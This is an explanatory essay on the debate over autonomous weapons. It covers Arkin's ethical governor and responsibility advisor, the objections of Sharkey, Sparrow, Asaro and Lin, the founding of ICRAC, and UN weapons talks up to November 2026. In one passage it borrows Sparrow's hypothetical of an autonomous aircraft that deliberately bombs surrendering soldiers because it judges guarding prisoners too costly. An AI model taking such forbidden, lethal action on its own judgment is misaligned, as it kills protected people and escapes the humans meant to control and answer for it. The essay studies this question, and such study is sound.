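He added that the calculation has to allow for the chance that the target is not there. According to the journalist Seymour Hersh, the CIA operators of a Predator in Afghanistan mistook a man for Osama bin Laden in 2002. Their missile killed three people, later reported to be local men collecting scrap metal. Informants can also lie. During the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese officials put people on an American assassination list to get rid of gambling debts or settle family quarrels.

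In all these examples people made the mistakes, and the first had a human in the loop. Sharkey admitted that commanders have no formula either and rely on subjective judgements almost daily. So the lack of a measure does not by itself show that people rather than machines should decide.

Sharkey's 2012 article states the objection better by separating two problems. The "easy" problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least damage. The US military already had software for this, called bugsplat. If there are 200 children in a school near the target, such a program might find a bomb that kills only 50 of them. The "hard" problem is deciding whether to attack at all.

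Arkin's governor handled the easy problem much as bugsplat did, and used its table of permitted harm for the hard one. The table has some merit, because lawyers could inspect it in advance and a robot would apply it the same way every time. Lin and colleagues asked whether a machine may kill one high-ranking combatant if doing so would also kill five civilians. They saw why it might need numbers to decide such cases, but noted that nobody had set them.

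The table's weakness is that military advantage changes during a battle. A bridge may be valuable in the morning and worthless once the enemy has crossed it. A commander can notice this and call off the attack, but a robot will keep using the morning's figure unless someone has foreseen the change. People are better placed because they can revise a judgement, even though their estimates are no more accurate than the table's.

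The philosopher Peter Asaro made a broader version of this point in *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (2010). He said he rather liked the governor but did not believe it could outperform people in general, because situations its designers did not anticipate keep arising in the real world. He would have used it to warn human operators, who could override it. He also wanted researchers to study how operators decide to kill and what information they need, and then build systems that help them decide better. Arkin's comparison between an improved robot and an unimproved soldier leaves out this option.

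### Who would answer for a wrongful death?

Sharkey often pointed out that robots, unlike people, can't be punished for breaking the laws of war. He said that being switched off would trouble a robot no more than it would trouble his washing machine. Sparrow (2007) had already developed this point into a full argument in *Killer Robots*.

Sparrow's premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He wrote that killing people without such responsibility treats them like vermin. He then imagined an autonomous aircraft that, without malfunctioning, deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow considered three candidates for blame.

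The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. And if the machine learns from experience, it may do things its programmers could not predict or control, and blaming them for those would be as unfair as blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for the shells that land off target, and Sparrow thought the same rule worked for the weapons of 2007. The rule becomes less fair as machines make more of the choices, until the officer is blamed for decisions that someone or something else made.

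Sparrow argued that the remaining candidate, the machine itself, could be held responsible only if we could punish it, and that we could punish it only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. He doubted that any machine ever could. If one did, it would have the moral standing of a person, and its death in place of a soldier would be as bad as the soldier's.

He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be blamed themselves. He concluded that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer held responsible for what the weapons do.

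In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin and colleagues agreed that someone must be responsible but argued that this could be arranged. Cruise missiles and the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically, already used force with some autonomy, and few people considered them unethical for that reason. The robot Arkin's team proposed would also follow written rules that people could inspect, and would not change them by learning during a mission. This is a good reply to the part of Sparrow's argument that depends on learning. But a robot with fixed rules can still surprise its operator when it meets a situation its designers did not foresee or when its sensors misread a scene.

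Their responsibility advisor was meant to settle the matter before the robot left base. The prototype took the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and the system checks that they are authorized.
2. They choose a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. They read each obligation to attack and tick a box to accept it. The program shows related cases from the news.
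4. They do the same for any prohibition that is new or has changed since their training.
5. They type their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The design also let one operator immediately stop the robot from firing. Overriding the governor to make the robot fire would take two people, ideally the operator and a superior, and the system would report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin's team thought it might be wiser to leave out the option of forcing the robot to fire.

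They report only one test, which checked that the program worked. A member of the team played an untrained user in two scenarios, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Experiments on whether the advisor made people follow the law more closely were still under way.

The advisor would close one part of the responsibility gap. After a wrongful killing, investigators would know who had sent the robot, under which rules, and what that person had read beforehand. Singer had asked for such a record. But it would not resolve Sparrow's difficulty, which was whether that person could fairly be blamed. If the robot mistakes a farmer for a soldier, the operator who approved its use knew the rules but could not have known that the sensors would fail. Typing their name gives operators no control over such a failure, and a soldier under orders may not be free to refuse.

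Arkin's position has some merit. Navies hold a captain answerable for a ship that runs aground while the captain is asleep, and most people accept this as part of the job. An operator could accept responsibility for a robot's mistakes in the same way, provided they knew how often it made them. That might justify dismissal or compensation, but hardly a conviction for a war crime, which was the case Sparrow had in mind. Arkin's team admitted that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve everything, and they also assigned responsibility to the people who write the rules and translate them into code. Lin and colleagues likewise thought that holding just the commander responsible might be too simple if the real cause was poor testing by the manufacturer. Asaro preferred to keep a human in the loop, partly because it makes clear who is responsible.

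### A conscience as an excuse

Sharkey also feared that the military would use the promise of an "artificial conscience" in its public relations to quiet opposition to autonomous weapons. Officials would argue that robots able to pick out lawful targets were coming soon, so the armed forces might as well go ahead now.

He later argued that the vocabulary was misleading too. In 2012 he wrote that if a court makes a care-home owner install a thermostat because the residents were freezing, nobody calls the thermostat ethical. Calling a robot "humane" can lead people to credit it with mercy and judgement that its program does not contain.

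Arkin included the misuse of ethics research in his own list of objections in 2009 but did not answer it specifically. He did argue that refusing military money would not keep a researcher from being involved in military work, because someone would eventually put any significant published work to military use. That is a fair defence of doing the research, but he would still have no control over when the army decides that the research is finished.

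Lin and colleagues thought such a tactic would be fairly easy to spot, though perhaps too late for the people harmed. They suggested judging an armed force's sincerity by how much it spent on robot ethics. By that measure the commitment was slight, since Arkin's part-time project cost very little compared with the Pentagon's planned spending on unmanned systems. But they also found that the Pentagon's 2007 roadmap did not contain the word "ethics", which suggests that its planners were not yet using the idea of a robot conscience to promote military robots.

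Later events bore out Sharkey's fear only in part. In 2012 the lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued against a ban, citing Arkin's work as evidence that roboticists were trying to program the rules of discrimination and proportionality. Sharkey complained that Arkin was the only roboticist they named and that Arkin had built neither ability. But a US defence advisory board that also discussed Arkin's work took a view closer to Sharkey's. It concluded that treating machines as if they could reason about morality distracts from writing proper rules of engagement for the people who use them.

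### How good is good enough?

Lin and colleagues supported Arkin's goal but doubted that it was near. They considered it acceptable to deploy autonomous robots once extensive testing showed that, on average, their mistakes were no worse than a typical soldier's. Until then, they thought, deployment might be immoral. They had in mind an accident in South Africa in October 2007, when a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's soldiers and wounding 14. They also warned that tests cannot cover every situation, because the software may run to millions of lines.

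Asaro thought this way of counting could mislead. Supporters of automation point to a case where people are too slow, such as a missile attack. If that case is rare and the automatic system can fail at any time, its failures may do more harm than slow human reactions would. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, he concluded in his 2008 paper, *How Just Could a Robot War Be?*, that robot soldiers are neither completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable under just war theory.

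Sharkey also wanted a test. In his letter of March 2008, he called for severe limits or a ban on autonomous weapons until they could pass an "innocents discrimination test" in real-life circumstances. His position was closer to that of Lin and colleagues than the tone of the debate suggests, although he doubted that any robot would pass. Neither he nor Lin and colleagues explained how to run such a test. Lin and colleagues wanted early trials held where there were no people, but such trials cannot show whether a robot can tell a civilian from a fighter.

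## How was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control founded, and what did it contribute to the UN talks?

Sharkey had called for severe limits or a ban on autonomous weapons in 2008, but governments were not discussing either. In September 2009 he and three other academics founded ICRAC in Sheffield to press governments to start. The others were Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, Peter Asaro of the New School in New York, and Robert Sparrow of Monash University in Australia. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013), in *Armed military robots*, recalled that the four had read each other's papers and found they shared concerns. One of the four attended the founding electronically.

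Sharkey told the journalist Gibson (2010) that he was no expert in ethics or law and that he contributed knowledge of the technology. Altmann knew about regulating nuclear weapons and nanotechnology. The bibliography in CNAS's *The Ethical Autonomy Project* lists his 2009 chapter on "preventive arms control" (restricting a weapon before armed forces adopt it widely) for unmanned military vehicles. Asaro and Sparrow were philosophers who worked on just war theory, the study of when and how it is right to fight.

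The founders saw that every branch of the US forces had included autonomous weapons in its plans since the early 2000s, while states had held no international discussion of the ethical and humanitarian problems. In *Predators or Plowshares?*, Sparrow (2009) complained that most of his fellow writers on the ethics of military robots ended by calling for more ethical debate instead of arms control. His article, published that spring, is the best guide to the reasoning behind much of ICRAC's programme.

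### The mission statement

In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders called for an urgent international discussion about arms control for military robots. They proposed that it consider five matters:

1. The potential of these robots to lower the threshold of armed conflict.
2. A prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, because machines should not make the decision to kill people.
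3. Limits on the range and weapons of systems with a human in the loop, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states.
4. A ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons.
5. A prohibition on robot weapons in space.

Most of this list is about preventing wars. Singer had already argued that leaders would fight more readily if they expected few casualties. Sparrow agreed, but he also described how robots could start a war that nobody wanted. An unmanned aircraft or submarine can stay on patrol much longer than a crewed one, since its operators work in shifts. A state could therefore keep armed robots permanently just outside a rival's airspace or waters. An attack from there would leave the rival very little time to respond, so the rival might mobilize in error. If the rival sent its own robots to shadow the first ones, the two sides would meet more often, and an accident between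 them could escalate.

Autonomous weapons would add the risk that a machine's decision to fire started the war. Sparrow expected states to build them anyway, reasoning much as Singer did that radio links are vulnerable and human operators are slow. Once an unmanned system could reliably beat a crewed one, a country at war would have to use autonomous weapons or accept a severe disadvantage. All states could end up worse off than if none had built them, even though each had acted sensibly.

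This argument does not depend on who was right about discrimination. Even a robot that never harmed a civilian could help start a war by waiting off a rival's coast. Arkin's ethical governor did not address this risk, because he had designed it to control conduct within a war. Sharkey's doubts about discrimination and Sparrow's argument about responsibility support the second point of the mission statement, but they give no reason to limit the range of a drone whose operator makes every decision to fire. Sparrow left both subjects out of his article for lack of space. He allowed that unmanned systems might make some aspects of war "more ethical", and he did not think that killing from a distance alone justified arms control, since people already tolerated naval shelling and area bombing.

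The third point of the mission statement follows from the worry about surprise attack. Sparrow's first choice was to restrict how far armed robots could travel and how long they could stay out. If states refused, he thought they might instead agree to keep such robots away from each other's territory in peacetime. At the very least, he wanted to cap the destructive power of the weapons that long-range robots carried.

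The founders gave no separate reasons for the points on nuclear weapons and space, but the same worry would explain them. A nuclear weapon on a loitering robot would make a surprise attack or a mistake far more destructive. Sparrow wrote that putting robots in space would greatly increase the risk of accidental war.

Sparrow admitted that a treaty would be hard to enforce. Two machines with the same engines, sensors and weapons can behave very differently if they run different software. Engineers could develop that software in a simulator and install it as an update, so inspectors would have no weapons test to observe. Much of the relevant research was also civilian, including work on robot football and search and rescue. Sparrow saw these problems as a reason to start early. A ban on autonomy would be the hardest to enforce, since an inspector can examine a fuel tank or a missile rack more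 easily than a program.

### Ban them all, or only some?

Other supporters of regulation doubted that a total ban would achieve it. Armin Krishnan, a security scholar whose book *Killer Robots* came out in 2009, argued that year that states should deal with the dangers before robotic weapons spread widely. But he thought a total ban was unlikely to succeed and might not be desirable. He preferred banning particular offensive types and writing special provisions for defensive ones. According to E-IR's *Author profile*, he still favoured international limits in 2013, especially on offensive roles.

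Krishnan's approach was practical for navies, which could keep the automatic guns they already used against incoming missiles. It works less well for mobile machines, because a robot that guards a base can later be used to attack a village.

ICRAC moved somewhat closer to his position at its first workshop, held in Berlin in September 2010. The participants produced a longer statement, which a majority approved and 21 people signed, including Krishnan. Some of the others disagreed with the text or its politics, and some could not sign because of where they worked. The signatories wanted a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons, but accepted that negotiators might make exceptions where automation was long established or was needed to protect people from an immediate threat. They also insisted that at least one person be personally responsible and legally accountable for every decision to use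 force.

The Berlin statement covered remotely controlled weapons in more detail than the mission statement did. Its signatories proposed limits on how many armed drones a state could field, how long the drones could stay in operation and how small they could be. They acknowledged that keeping people in control might make armed robots less effective, especially against each other, and said they would welcome that.

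Not everyone took the group seriously. A post on the robotics blog BotJunkie, which ICRAC keeps in its press archive, called the new committee well intentioned but "kinda ridiculous". The Register's *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots*, published after the Berlin meeting, made fun of the founders' other interests, such as Asaro's documentary about a robot capable of love. The article also made one serious argument, suggesting that if American drone strikes stopped, crewed bombers would probably replace them and kill far more people. It added that human beings had decided to bomb Dresden and Tokyo.

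This is a reasonable objection to banning drones, and it resembles Arkin's insistence on comparing robots with real soldiers. But the Berlin group wanted only to restrict remotely controlled drones, and the objection is irrelevant to accidental war.

### From Berlin to Geneva

Organizations with more campaigning experience brought the subject to governments. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group, had worked on the international bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and he approached ICRAC early on. In an article for Article 36, Bolton, Nash and Moyes compared autonomous weapons to landmines. A mine reacts to the pressure of a foot and a robot might react to a shape on an infrared sensor, but in both cases a signal triggers the violence without a person deciding. They wanted states to draw a "red line" at fully autonomous targeting.

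Human Rights Watch contacted ICRAC in February 2012 to discuss how autonomous weapons related to the laws of war. That October the two organizations met Article 36 and other groups in New York and agreed to campaign for a treaty banning the weapons. Human Rights Watch published its report *Losing Humanity* in November, and three days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. The coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the British parliament on 23 April 2013. In May Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked the Human Rights Council to call for national moratoria on lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on an international framework.

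In autumn 2013 Austria, Egypt, France, Pakistan and other countries called for talks on autonomous weapons, according to the website of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. France was about to chair the annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. France consulted the other members, while ICRAC released a statement signed by 272 engineers and other experts. In November the member states agreed to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons.

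Eighty-seven countries took part in the four-day meeting in Geneva in May 2014. Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, wrote that he debated Arkin there on whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war. Sharkey proposed that delegates discuss how much control people had over a machine instead of trying to define how autonomous it was. His account does not include Arkin's reply. Asaro told the delegates that morality required people to control every decision to kill.

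Several governments already held similar views. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom stressed "meaningful human control" over attacks, while the United States spoke of "appropriate" human involvement. Only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The Czech Republic and Israel said such weapons might be desirable, though Sharkey thought nobody defended them vigorously.

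### Who put the subject on the agenda?

Two days after the meeting ended, Sharkey announced that ICRAC had fulfilled the first part of its mission. States had begun the discussion its founders had asked for, but ICRAC was only one of the groups behind it. The defence association AFCEA writes that Heyns "is widely credited with sparking this debate". Altmann and colleagues themselves wrote that governments began to discuss the matter seriously only after the Human Rights Watch report and the American directive of November 2012.

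The evidence that ICRAC started the campaign is stronger than the evidence that it persuaded governments. Both Moyes and Human Rights Watch came to ICRAC, and Bolton and colleagues named its four founders as the academics who had urged states to act. But Bolton and colleagues also recommended Singer's *Wired for War* as an overview, and Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor at the UN, was writing about lethal robots before the campaign began. The subject might well have reached Geneva without ICRAC, though perhaps later and with fewer technical experts supporting a ban.

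Much of ICRAC's programme did not reach the UN talks. In his announcement, Sharkey quoted only two of the five points, the threshold of conflict and the prohibition on autonomous weapons. The CCW covers conventional weapons, so it was not the forum for banning nuclear-armed robots. Limits on remotely controlled drones would have affected aircraft that some of the participating states were using.

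The case for the prohibition also shifted towards the laws of war, which Human Rights Watch had asked ICRAC about and which became the focus of the debate in Geneva. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) noted that researchers had paid comparatively little attention to the effect of autonomous weapons on peace between states, which had been the first item on ICRAC's list in 2009.

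### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW talks continued for twelve more years. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report on what an agreement might contain. The report included limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack, similar to the "kill boxes" that Sharkey, and Lin and colleagues, had discussed in 2008. The experts also agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that they had not agreed on any specific prohibition.

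The member states then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what the experts should do next. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) compared the main proposals with the outcome:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
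| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair (Peru) | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal status is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American delegation argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued, much as Arkin had, that using autonomous functions properly could reduce the danger to civilians. Most governments wanted more than a non-binding document. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favor of binding rules halfway through the conference.

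The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Supporters of a treaty therefore had to keep weakening their text until the last objector accepted it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed. On Friday afternoon it still provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, "an instrument" had replaced the protocol, but states would still "negotiate" it and it would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those terms too. By 3:30 a.m. the draft no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

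Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the talks took place behind closed doors. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected. But *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), relayed activists' complaints about both Russia and the United States.

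The decision was still a small advance. Since 2023 the experts had been collecting elements for a possible agreement, and now they have to write one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement but accepted that others might view it less favourably.

In 1995, despite the consensus rule, CCW members adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and stayed out. But they could also use the consensus rule to keep negotiations from starting.

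No single country can block a decision in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. But the vote could not change how the CCW makes decisions. The experts meet again on 1 March 2027. Their 2028 report is to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, and any one state can block that recommendation too.
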